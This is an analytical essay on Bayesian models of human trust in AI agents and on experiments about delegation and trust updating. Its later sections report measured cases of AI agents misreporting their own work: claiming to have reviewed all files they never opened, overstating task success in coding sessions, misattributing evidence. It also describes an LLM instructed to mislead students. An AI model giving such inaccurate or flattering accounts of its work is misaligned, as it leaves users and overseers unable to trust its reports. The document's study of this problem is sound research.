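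Participants also carried trust from one task to the next. Someone whose trust was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a prior 3 to 4 points higher. The larger figure comes from a model that doesn't account for some people being more trusting in general, so part of it may reflect temperament. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with a prior about 8 points higher. But when the experimenters left stated trust out of the model, the accuracy of the previous task also predicted the next prior, and participants had no control over that accuracy.

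Carry-over does little harm in the long run because it only shifts the prior. A participant who leaves the image task with a trust of 85 instead of 45 would begin the next task 12 to 16 points higher. If her prior has a strength of 10 and she follows Bayes' rule, half of that difference remains after ten outcomes and less than a tenth after 100. But a user who asks her assistant for one travel plan a year would still have nearly all of the difference after the first plan.

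Trust predicted delegation only loosely in this experiment. Participants became gradually more likely to delegate as their trust rose, rather than switching at a single threshold. Ten more points of trust raised the odds of delegating by 17 to 20%, while confidence in their own ability lowered the odds. Some of this looseness is reasonable, since the right threshold depends on a person's chance of succeeding alone, which differs between people and tasks. Still, the loose link suggests that correcting people's trust would only partly correct their decisions about delegating.

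### Reports that stay where they are

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the data from this experiment, which was their own, and found that few individual responses matched the average of one half. Stated trust did not change at all in 67.3% of trials, and it changed by less than 5 points in 76.4%. The slope was 0.494 across all reports that they could compare with the benchmark, and 0.949 across those in which trust changed.

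The second figure, 0.949, is the slope for only the reports that moved, and dropping the zeros raises the slope whatever caused them. A slope so close to 1 therefore doesn't show that participants ignored most outcomes and responded to the rest as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a participant's trust rises by 2 points after each success when it should rise by 4, but she moves the slider only once a change of at least 4 points has built up. In a run of successes, her report stays put after one and rises by 4 after the next. Each movement is the size Bayes' rule requires for one success, although she learns at half the proper speed throughout. Biswas and colleagues treat 0.949 as a description of the reports and don't claim it is anyone's rate of learning, because they can't distinguish a belief that didn't change from one that changed too little to report.

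In all 30 trials, some participants never changed their stated trust within a task. They had as much reason to change it as the other participants, because the outcomes they saw differed just as much from what they expected. Both groups started each task with trust about 30 points away from the assistant's accuracy. By the end of a task, participants who never changed their trust were still 30 points away, and the rest were 21 points away.

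People may also keep their beliefs unchanged because the evidence agrees with what they already think. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to judge from photographs whether someone was over 21, before and after an AI gave its opinion. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI arrives at its opinions.) Participants with a firm view hardly changed their judgment when the AI agreed, and changed it most when it disagreed. If participants had applied Bayes' rule with a fixed accuracy for the AI, the undecided would have changed their judgment most.

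That experiment concerns beliefs about an answer, and beliefs about an AI's reliability may behave differently, but Biswas and colleagues found a similar pattern in reported trust. It was less likely to change when it was already high, and less likely to change after a success than after an equally surprising failure. In the extreme case, a user would ignore successes while her trust was high but react to every failure. Her trust could then only fall until it was low enough for successes to raise it again, and that level doesn't depend on the agent's reliability.

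### What slow learning costs

The effect of people taking half the Bayesian step depends on which quantity they halve. Suppose a user's prior has a strength of 10, and successes and failures arrive at the expected rate. Under Bayes' rule, the share of her initial error left after n outcomes is the weight of the prior, 10/(10 + n), which is 9% after 100 outcomes. The first outcome removes 1/11 of the gap between her trust and the agent's reliability, the second removes 1/12 of what is left, and so on. If each outcome instead removes half that share, the fraction of the error left is (1 − 1/22) × (1 − 1/24) × …, which is close to the square root of the Bayesian figure. The user then has 30% of her initial error left after 100 outcomes and needs about 1,200 outcomes to bring it down to 9%.

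Two other rules fit the phrase "half the Bayesian step". The user might count each outcome as half an outcome, which is the same as doubling the strength of her prior. Or her trust might always be halfway between its starting value and the Bayesian answer. The table compares these rules for a user who starts with a trust of 0.9 in an agent that succeeds half the time. In the running example, she loses 2 on each task she delegates to this agent.

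| How the user updates | Initial error left after 10 outcomes | Initial error left after 100 outcomes | Tasks delegated before trust falls to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 9% | 10 |
| Each outcome counts as half | 67% | 17% | 20 |
| Each outcome closes half the usual share of the gap | 71% | 30% | about 30 |
| Trust goes half way to the Bayesian answer | 75% | 55% | no limit |

The first three users lose 20, 40 and about 60 before they stop delegating. The anchored user's trust approaches 0.7 from above, and she never stops delegating, even though the agent fails half its tasks.

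Ten trials per task are too few to tell which of the three slow rules people follow. Participants who changed their reports at all finished with about 69% of their initial error, which is consistent with all three. Biswas and colleagues fitted 18 updating rules to each participant's reports on each task. "No change" fitted best in 35.5% of cases, and a rule that responds at different rates to good and bad news came second, at 26.1%. When they tested the method on reports simulated from known rules, it identified "no change" correctly 60% of the time and each of the others less than half the time, so the shares above are rough. They still suggest that many people treat successes and failures differently, which has worse consequences than updating slowly.

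### When failures count for more

Guo and Yang's Beta model already allowed for this by giving successes and failures separate weights. They tested it on 39 people who each did 100 trials with four simulated drones. The drones flagged possible threats in images and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and the participants rated their trust after every trial. For most participants, the best-fitting weight was larger for a failure than for a success. Given a person's first ten ratings and one in every ten after that, the model predicted the others with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models.

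If failures count double, 100 tasks with an agent of p = 0.9 give 90 points for successes and 20 for the ten failures. The user's trust approaches 90/110, or 0.82, and more outcomes only make her surer of that figure. This is still above the delegation threshold of 0.7, so she still delegates, correctly. With p = 0.8, her trust settles at 80/120, or 0.67, so she does the work herself, which yields 6, when delegating would yield 7. More evidence does not change her mind. Under the rule for good and bad news that Biswas and colleagues fitted, trust has the same long-run average but keeps fluctuating around it.

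One reason for caution is that Guo and Yang modelled participants' trust ratings, which were separate from their ratings of the drones' reliability. A person annoyed by a miss may lower her trust rating without changing her estimate of how often the drones are right.

The model also did not fit some people at all. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three groups, and *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found the same three among 130 people. It classed 91 as "Bayesian decision makers", 25 as "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low throughout, and 14 as "oscillators", whose trust fluctuated in ways that the outcomes did not explain. "Bayesian decision maker" is too strong a label, because it means only that a person's trust changes gradually, reacts more to failures than to successes and eventually settles on a value, which may be the wrong one.

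The disbelievers depart from the rule in both ways, but more strongly. On average, their fitted prior has a mean of 0.18 and a strength of about 400, and a failure weighs 15 times as much as a success. After 100 tasks with an agent that succeeds at 90% of them, a person with these parameters would have raised her trust only to 0.22. With unlimited tasks, her trust would settle at 0.37, and she would steadily delegate only to an agent that is more than 97% reliable.

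People's attitudes toward automation seem to predict where their trust starts better than how it changes. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022), the disbelievers expected less of automation than the other two groups did, while the groups differed only slightly in personality. Biswas and colleagues, however, found that neither general trust in automation nor knowledge of AI predicted whose reports would stay the same.

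### Trust games with AI partners

Economists study trust with a game in which one player decides whether to hand money to a partner, who may return it with a gain or keep it. When the same pair plays repeatedly, the first player can learn how often the partner reciprocates. The meta-analysis *Trust learning in the repeated trust game* found evidence of this learning in nearly all the analyses it reports. People learned less when the experimenters had first led them to think the partner was untrustworthy.

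Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had 148 people play 20 rounds with each of six partners, some presented as human and some as AI. A program controlled all six, and each returned money with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Participants at first invested equally in both kinds of partner but came to invest more in the AI partners. They were less likely to stop investing after a loss to an AI than after a loss to a human, and their fitted learning rate for bad outcomes was lower with AI partners, with no difference for good outcomes. Investment in human partners fell faster the less often they returned money, but the return rate had no significant effect on how investment in AI partners changed over time.

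This is consistent with the drone results, because Tan and colleagues compared an AI's failures with a human's, while Guo and Yang compared an AI's failures with its own successes. People could forgive machines more than they forgive each other and still give an AI's failures more weight than its successes. But it matters to the user whether she gives failures too much weight or too little. If she counts failures half as much as successes, her trust in an agent with p = 0.6 settles at 60/80, or 0.75. She then delegates every task and gets 5 instead of 6.

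*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports an even weaker response to an AI partner's record. In the study, 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Most played against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A chat before play raised cooperation with it from 49% to 84%. When players could chat before every round, they tended to match a human partner's cooperation or defection but to cooperate with the AI unconditionally. They lost little by this, because GPT-5.2 opened cooperatively and rarely defected first. With the same strategy, they would lose more against a partner that cooperated at first and then began to defect.

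### Weeks and years of use

The drone experiment took about an hour, but people may use an AI agent for years. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, covers longer periods. It includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, as well as interviews with logistics professionals who had worked with an AI planning tool for several years. Across its studies, some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, so they relied on the system too much or too little for a while. People grew more tolerant of a system's errors as they became familiar with it.

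Bayes' rule partly predicts growing tolerance of failures. If a user's trust is 0.9 and rests on the equivalent of ten outcomes, one failure lowers it by 0.08. If it rests on 200, the same failure lowers it by less than 0.005. This tolerance becomes a mistake when an update has changed the system. The thesis also found that trust and reliance changed differently over time, much as trust and delegation were only loosely related in the experiment with the simulated assistant.

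Over months of use, the user changes too. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues that studies of trust over time overlook whether people keep their ability to reason independently, and notes that AI support can improve people's performance while making them worse at judging their own accuracy. The threshold for delegating falls as the user loses skill, and is only 0.6 for someone who succeeds alone nine times in ten. If lack of practice reduces the programmer's solo success rate to 90%, an agent with p = 0.65 becomes worth using even though it hasn't improved. If she hasn't noticed her decline, she will keep applying the old, higher threshold.

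### When nobody reveals the outcome

In the assistant and drone experiments and in Tan and colleagues' trust game, participants learned the result of each round. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without this feedback. Students discussed five reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong one with others. In the fifth, it argued with both groups against a correct answer that the student had been very confident about.

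Among students who saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model with the good record talked 67% out of a correct answer, compared with 21% for the model with the bad record. Among students who never saw the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four conversations with a model that was always wrong had not made these students detectably harder to mislead.

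In an earlier experiment in the same series, even students who saw the correct answers recognised that the bad adviser was often wrong but did not learn why. They thought it about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to be following instructions to mislead them, though Jones and colleagues had given it such instructions. The reason hardly mattered for predicting the next answer in this experiment. It would matter if the adviser's behaviour depended on how much the student trusted it, because the student should then forecast differently after honest mistakes than after deliberate ones.

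The experimenters decided in advance when this model would mislead. It gave some students good advice four times and then misled them, but it could not time the switch based on how much they trusted it. It did not report on its own work either. The simulated assistant and the drones also had fixed accuracy, and the participants did not have to rely on the system that had failed to learn of the failure. So none of these experiments tests how people's trust responds to an agent that reports its own failures as successes.

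## Using the AI's reports when outcomes are not checked

A user who never checks outcomes can still calculate her agent's reliability from its reports if she knows its misreport rate, m. If she doesn't know m, she may never learn how reliable the agent is, however many reports she reads.

### What one report is worth

The strength of a report as evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of that report after a real success divided by its probability after a failure. If the agent reports every real success as a success, "done" has a probability of 1 after a success and m after a failure, so its likelihood ratio is 1/m. A programmer whose trust is 0.7 starts with odds of 7 to 3 that the agent will complete the task she has just delegated. If m is 0.5, "done" doubles the odds to 14 to 3, or a probability of 0.82. If m is 0.1, "done" raises the odds to 70 to 3, or a probability of 0.96.

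A longer report isn't necessarily stronger evidence. A page of notes about which tests passed is stronger evidence of success than "done" only if the agent is less likely to write such a page after a failure.

These probabilities are for the task just finished, and a reported success is weaker evidence about the next one. The earlier agent was equally likely to have a reliability of 0.9 or 0.5. If m is 0.5, it reports success 95% of the time at the higher reliability and 75% of the time at the lower. One reported success therefore raises trust from 0.70 to 0.72, whereas a checked success raised it to 0.76. A reported failure lowers trust to 0.57, as a checked failure would, because this agent never reports a success as a failure.

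### Recovering reliability from reports

Over many tasks, the agent reports success whenever it succeeds and also in a fraction m of its failures. Its reported success rate, R, is therefore

R = p + (1 − p)m.

The agent's true success rate, p, is often easier to work out from its failures. The agent reports a failure only when it fails and doesn't misreport, so 1 − R = (1 − p)(1 − m). If it reports success 90% of the time and m is 0.5, the 10% of tasks it reports as failures are half of its real failures. It therefore fails 20% of the time, and p is 0.8. In general, p = (R − m)/(1 − m).

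| Reported success rate | p if m = 0 | p if m = 0.2 | p if m = 0.5 | p if m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |

Even when the user knows m, she learns more slowly from reports than from checked outcomes, because dividing by 1 − m magnifies the sampling noise. For an agent with p = 0.8 and m = 0.5, she needs 2.25 times as many reports as checked outcomes to estimate p equally well. If m is 0.9, she needs about twelve times as many.

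A rough estimate of m may be enough to decide whether to delegate. With R = 0.9, the agent's reliability is above the threshold of 0.7 if m is below two-thirds. With R = 0.8, m has to be below one-third. A user could take m from published measurements of similar agents, which the next section covers, or estimate it by auditing some of the tasks that her agent reports as successes.

### When the misreport rate is unknown

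Without any such information, p is not identified, because the programmer can learn R but cannot separate it into p and m. An agent with p = 0.9 that never misreports has a reported success rate of 0.9. So does an agent with p = 0.5 that reports 80% of its failures as successes, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If tasks are independent, every possible sequence of reports is equally probable from either agent. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1 after any number of reports, and Bayes' rule does not change her probabilities for the two.

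If the agent never reports a success as a failure, its reported success rate R is an upper bound on its reliability p. The reports give no useful lower bound, because an agent that fails at everything and reports 90% of its failures as successes has R = 0.9.

Suppose the programmer thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent is honest and a 20% chance that it misreports. Her trust is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and it stays there however many reports arrive. A *naive* user counts every reported success as a real one, so her trust settles at 0.9. Both users delegate because their trust is above 0.7. If the agent is the misreporting one, each user loses 2 on every task compared with doing it herself, and neither can discover this from the reports.

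As in the earlier example of the hundred agents, a trust of 0.82 is correct on average if the programmer's 80% and 20% match the actual mix, and it can lead to better decisions than the naive user's 0.9. Suppose a success is worth 20 instead of 10, which raises the delegation threshold to 0.85. The naive user delegates and averages 15.4 per task, while the programmer does the work herself and gets 16.

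But 0.82 is 0.08 too low for every honest agent and 0.32 too high for every misreporting one, so her trust doesn't track the reliability of the agent she is using. In the running example, she loses an average of 0.4 per task because she can't tell the two kinds apart.

Allowing for more than two possibilities doesn't solve the problem. If the programmer starts by treating every combination of p and m as equally plausible, and 90% of an endless run of reports are successes, she learns only that (1 − p)(1 − m) = 0.1. The real failure rate could still be anything from 10% to 100%. Averaging p over her posterior gives a trust of 0.61, so she does the work herself. If the agent is honest, with p = 0.9, she permanently forgoes 2 per task.

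### Same reports, different conclusions

A colleague who reads the same reports might think there is only a 40% chance that the agent is honest. Her trust is then 0.66, so she doesn't delegate, while the programmer does. Both correctly expect a 90% chance that the next report will claim success, but further reports won't settle their disagreement about how likely the work is to have been done.

This seems to conflict with Leonard Savage's well-known 1954 argument that a Bayesian who gives the truth a nonzero probability will eventually learn it from informative evidence. Two people with very different priors should therefore end up agreeing if they see the same evidence. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that this agreement depends on people knowing how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. Slight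 doubt about those probabilities can be enough to keep them from ever agreeing.

In the simplest example, two people want to know whether A or B is true, and both see the same endless series of signals, each *a* or *b*. In the standard version, they know how often signals match the truth. If the figure is 75%, then 75% of signals are *a* when A is true and 25% are *a* when B is true, so both people learn which is true. Now suppose one person is almost sure that the figure lies in a narrow band around 74%, and the other is almost sure that it lies in a narrow band around 76%, and the bands don't overlap. Each also assigns a tiny probability to the figure being anything at all, in which case the signals don't indicate whether A or B is true.

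Suppose 76% of the signals are *a*. The second person concludes that A is true. The first person decides that the signals are uninformative, because 76% is outside her band, and goes back to her prior. If one person's prior for A was 1/3 and the other's was 2/3, their final beliefs differ by at least about 1/3, whatever the share of *a* signals. This remains true as the bands narrow and the tiny probability shrinks towards zero. Before they see any signals, each is almost certain that she will learn the truth and that the other will not.

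Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every version of the standard model, some arbitrarily small doubts have this effect, though not all do. In the example, the effect requires both the uncertainty and the slight difference between the two people's expectations. If they had the same small uncertainty and exactly the same view of the signals, they would almost certainly end up close together.

The thickness of the prior's tails, meaning how slowly its probability falls away from the value a person expects, also matters. Suppose two people start undecided between A and B. One expects signals to match the truth about 60% of the time, and the other expects about 80%. If 80% of the signals are *a*, the second person becomes sure of A. The first expected 60% under A and 40% under B, so she is off by 0.2 if A is true and by 0.4 if B is true. If her uncertainty follows a normal distribution with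 a standard deviation of 0.05, an error of 0.2 is more than ten billion times as probable as one of 0.4, so she becomes sure of A too. But if the probability falls only with the square of the distance, the smaller error is just four times as probable. Her belief in A then stops at 0.8, and narrowing her uncertainty doesn't raise it.

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that thick tails often arise when someone is unsure how wide a thin-tailed distribution should be. This seems to describe a user who thinks her agent's misreport rate is low but doesn't know how much to trust that impression.

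The result is less alarming for a single user, because Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that as her uncertainty about the signals shrinks, the probability she gives to learning the truth approaches one. The programmer who is 99% sure that her agent is honest will usually be right if the 99% is well founded. But she can't count on a shared log of reports to persuade a sceptical colleague. Their views may even seem to converge at first. In one of the paper's calculations, with bands a thousandth wide, the expected disagreement fell for a while and then began to grow rapidly after about 30 signals.

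### When good reports lower trust

Too much good news can also make people doubt its source. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a university president who has heard that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate for promotion with five papers there looks better to her than one with three, but if a candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

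The same can happen with an agent's reports. Say the programmer gives a new agent a 60% probability of being honest with p = 0.9, a 35% probability of being honest with p = 0.5, and a 5% probability of having p = 0.5 and reporting success every time. Her trust starts at 0.74, and every report she then gets is a success. At first, this mainly counts against the honest mediocre agent, which would have reported some failures, and after five reports her trust reaches 0.84. From then on, it mainly counts against the honest good agent, which should also have reported a failure by now. After 24 successes, her trust is just below 0.7 and she stops delegating. After 50, it is 0.52.

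An occasional reported failure would have prevented this decline, since in her model only an honest agent reports failures. The decline also depends on her prior. If she had allowed for an honest agent that succeeds 99% of the time, the unbroken run of reported successes would have favoured that agent for much longer.

Other people's continued use of an agent can also be poor evidence of its reliability. *Learning about Informativeness* (Huang, 2024) models a series of investors who each receive a private recommendation from the same AI system and see what earlier investors did. An outside evaluator sees only their decisions. If the system is informative, the investors eventually settle on the right decision. They can also settle on a decision if the system is useless but rarely gives strong recommendations, because hardly anyone gets a recommendation strong enough to make her decide differently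 from earlier investors. The evaluator then can't be sure whether the system is informative. She learns that a system is useless only if it keeps producing strong, conflicting recommendations, so that the investors never stop switching decisions.

### Judging a source by whether it agrees

People who can't see outcomes often compare what a source tells them with what they already believe. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the example of someone who reads an acquaintance's claim that vaccines cause autism. She doubts the claim, so she trusts the acquaintance less, but she may also become slightly less sure of her own view. They call this belief-based updating, as opposed to outcome-based updating, which relies on known results. They cite experiments by Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics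 and Message Content*, as evidence that laypeople do something like this.

The philosopher Erik Olsson turned the idea into a Bayesian model. Here a source's reliability is the probability that what it asserts is true, rather than its success rate at tasks. Let h be the user's belief in a claim and r the average of her distribution over the source's reliability. When the source asserts the claim, her belief becomes

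rh / (rh + (1 − r)(1 − h)).

At the same time, she multiplies the weight of each possible reliability x by xh + (1 − x)(1 − h), the probability, given her earlier beliefs, that a source with reliability x would have made the assertion. She then rescales the weights.

Suppose the programmer is 90% sure that the database is making a web page slow, and she never finds out the actual cause. She starts with a Beta(2, 1) distribution for the reliability of the agent's diagnoses, with a mean of 0.67. If the agent also blames the database, her belief rises to 0.95 and her estimate of the agent's reliability rises to 0.74. If it blames something else, they fall to 0.82 and 0.55.

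Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model allows for only two kinds of source, one that is always right and one that makes assertions at random. Unlike Olsson's model, it doesn't allow for a source that is usually wrong. Suppose the programmer thinks the two kinds are equally likely, and the random kind asserts a claim half the time. If the source asserts a claim she thought 90% probable, her probability that it is always right rises from 50% to 64%. If it asserts a claim she thought 10% probable, that probability falls to 17%. If the source contradicts itself, she knows it is the random kind.

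But allowing for such a source doesn't ensure that it can be detected. Suppose the programmer is undecided about a question that the agent always gets wrong. In Olsson's model, hearing the same wrong answer three times makes her 90% sure of it and raises her estimate of the agent's reliability from 0.67 to 0.75, exactly as three right answers would.

Some of this confidence comes from double counting. The programmer's belief came from the agent, and she then credits the agent for agreeing with it. Merdes and colleagues explain that this error arises when users update on one report at a time and keep only their current belief and their current estimate of the source. These two are no longer independent after the first report. A correct calculation would account for that dependence and, in this example, make her 80% sure after three answers instead of 90%.

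Even the correct calculation can't replace missing outcomes. Suppose she asks the agent the same yes-or-no question a thousand times, in separate sessions with independent errors, and it answers yes 800 times. The agent's reliability on this question is 0.8 if yes is right and 0.2 if yes is wrong, and the answers fit both cases equally well. Her Beta(2, 1) prior made 0.8 four times as plausible as 0.2, so she ends up 80% sure of yes, and a million more answers in the same proportion would not change that. With a flat prior, she would be 50% sure. This is the same identification problem as before, except that the unknown is the agent's reliability on the question instead of its misreport rate.

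### How well agreement works as a substitute

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) used simulations to compare strategies for judging the quality of evidence, and identified conditions in which no strategy helps. A follow-up by Merdes and colleagues gave simulated users ten reports on a claim, varying the source's reliability from 0 to 1. One group updated its estimate of the source's reliability by Olsson's rule, another used a one-report-at-a-time version of Bovens and Hartmann's rule, and a third kept its estimate at 0.66. When users started undecided about the claim, all three groups ended with beliefs of about the same accuracy, and none coped with a source that was usually wrong.

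Knowing how often claims of that kind are true helped somewhat. When users of Olsson's rule knew that nearly all or nearly none were true, they estimated the source's reliability well, because this knowledge didn't come from the source. Their beliefs about the claims improved less. With a highly reliable source, those beliefs were even less accurate than those of users who never changed their estimate of its reliability, because users of Olsson's rule relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored its reports.

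Talking to others doesn't reliably correct such errors. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, simulated groups of 50 people who gathered evidence about a true claim and told some of the others what they thought. When the evidence was right 66% of the time, people who updated their trust in their sources approached the truth faster at first, but people with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs, the group that updated trust split permanently into opposing camps. Once someone thinks a source is usually wrong, she treats its disagreement as evidence for her own view.

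*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether real users judge an AI by how often it agrees with them. In the first of three experiments, 301 people predicted whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. They made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. Earlier participants had answered the first 20 cases confidently and mostly in the same way. Every model was right on 70% of these cases, but one matched the usual human answer on 40% of them, another on 70% and a third on all of them. Nobody learned which predictions were correct.

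All the models then made identical predictions on ten harder cases. People relied more on the model that had agreed with them most than on the one that had agreed least, and rated the former as more accurate and more competent. The pattern was the same whether the model's later predictions were right or wrong.

Simple arithmetic shows when agreement is a good guide. On yes-or-no questions, suppose that the user is right with probability u, the model with probability p, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

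A = pu + (1 − p)(1 − u).

If u is 0.95, she agrees with a model of p = 0.9 on 86% of questions and with a model of p = 0.5 on 50%, so she can tell which model is better by how often she agrees with each. If she knows u, she can also calculate p from the rate of agreement. But if u is 0.5, she agrees with every model half the time and can't learn anything about p this way.

Shared errors are worse, because agreement can then favour the less accurate model. Suppose the programmer is right 80% of the time. An independent model with p = 0.9 agrees with her on 74% of questions, while a model that makes exactly the same mistakes as she does agrees with her on 100% and is right on only 80%. If she picks the second, she gives up advice that could have corrected her, and its constant agreement makes her surer of her mistakes. She would do better to compare the models on questions whose answers she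 has checked independently, such as the cause of a bug she has already fixed, than on questions where she only feels confident.

A single overall accuracy figure, without feedback on individual cases, was enough to change how much people relied on a model. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, with 466 people, participants learned after the first 20 cases that their model had been right on either 50% or 80% of them. They relied more on the more accurate model, and the experiment found no overall effect of earlier agreement on reliance. The accuracy figure would have to come from checked outcomes, because a success rate calculated from the agent's own reports is only R.

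The third experiment, with 402 people, again gave no feedback, but varied how confident people were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Confident disagreements made people rely on the model less if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they felt sure about, but had no detectable effect if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure about. A programmer working in an unfamiliar language could be agreeing with the agent mostly on points she couldn't have judged herself. She may then pay too little attention when it contradicts something she does know.

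## How accurate AI agents' reports of their work are

A user needs a value for m to work out an agent's reliability from its reports, and measured values vary widely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims of completion with the final state of a test environment. In customer-service tasks where only the agent could act on the system, agents reported success in 45–48% of their failures. In telecom tasks where the simulated customer could also act on the system, the figure was 3%. Coding agents that explicitly stated whether they had succeeded reported success in 75.8% of their failures.

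Suppose the programmer's agent reports success on 90% of its tasks, and m is the share of its failures that it reports as successes. Its reliability would be 0.90 if m were 3%, 0.81 if m were 47%, and 0.59 if m were 75.8%. She should delegate in the first two cases and do the work herself in the third.

Advani's figures are close to m because they are shares of failures. Most other studies measure something else, such as the share of all reports that contain a false claim, so their percentages can't be used directly in the formula.

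### Reviews that claim to be complete

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used a benchmark called OverclaimBench to test whether agents had opened the files they were supposed to review. It has five tasks: a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a review of mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on a software team's backlog. Each task has between 100 and 519 files, few enough for any of the proprietary models to take in at once. The prompts asked agents to state the scope of their review. Twelve models did each task 20 times, except for the three code tasks, which Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

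Smyth and colleagues counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In these 774 incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review 409 times, didn't mention the gap 213 times, and admitted it 152 times. Its report was therefore misleading in 80.4% of these runs. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had listed and compiled all 221 modules of a program, but it had not read 85 of them.

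Pooled over the whole test, claims of full review were true at most 47% of the time (366 of 775). Only 366 runs covered every file, so at most 366 of these claims were true, and 409 were false. The real figure is lower if some of the complete runs made no such claim. A reader who knew only that 32% of runs were complete could raise that probability to at most 47% after reading the claim.

The models differed considerably, as this selection shows:

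| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs that misled the reader | Highest possible share of full-review claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% | 33% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 85% | 0% |

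Grok-4.6 misled mostly by not mentioning what it hadn't read, and it made only eight false claims, so its explicit claims could deserve more trust than those of the other models. When Claude Opus 5 hadn't read everything, it always either said so or falsely claimed that it had.

False claims were also associated with worse work. Each task contained one to four planted defects. Runs that covered every file missed 32.4% of them, while runs that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58.2%. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was unfinished. As the 32.4% shows, an agent can report its work truthfully and still do it poorly. Some of the runs that covered every file had opened them all but read less than half of the text.

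In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, helper agents to which the main agent hands part of the work. Requiring them raised the number of complete runs from 258 to 405 out of 600, but it also raised the share of incomplete runs that misled the reader, from 80.7% to 93.8%. A user who had measured the 80.7% rate without subagents and kept using it once they were required would have overestimated how many runs were complete. If she treated every report that didn't admit a gap as a claim of completeness, she would have seen such claims in 98% of the runs with subagents and calculated that about 90% of all those runs were complete, when 68% were.

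### Reports from real coding sessions

Agents may report differently when real developers give them ordinary work. Yang and colleagues compared 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share, with the conversation and tool records that preceded each report. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or did not support. Of those reports, 100 had two or more such claims.

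This figure is a share of all reports, including those on tasks that succeeded, and an unsupported claim can turn out to be true, so it isn't a misreport rate. It also describes only this sample. The developers were early adopters working in public repositories, and the records were not enough to settle some claims.

To see what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They found four kinds, and a few claims fitted more than one:

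- Overstated task success made up 69.3%. One agent tested a plugin on its own with a simulated client and said it should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.
- Misreported observations made up 13.3%. An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten.
- Faulty technical explanations made up 12.4%. An agent named one audio component as the cause of a silent player, though nothing it had observed isolated that component.
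- Misattributed evidence made up 8.3%. An agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version.

Most of these reports accompanied real work, so a user could have found the edits and passing tests that the agent mentioned and still believed a false conclusion.

Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median agent time was 5.6 minutes, and a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, although the failing software may have annoyed them as much as the report did.

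The extra loss from misreported failures raises the delegation threshold. In the running example, if half of failures are misreported (m = 0.5) and untangling each of these adds 2 to the programmer's loss, her average loss per failure rises by 1 and the threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.73.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare an agent's report with records of its work. It splits the report into claims, checks them for the four kinds of error, and quotes its evidence for each judgment. In a test on 2,356 claims, FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and gives faithful and unfaithful claims equal weight. The same model scored 80.42% when given only a plain request to find unfaithful claims.

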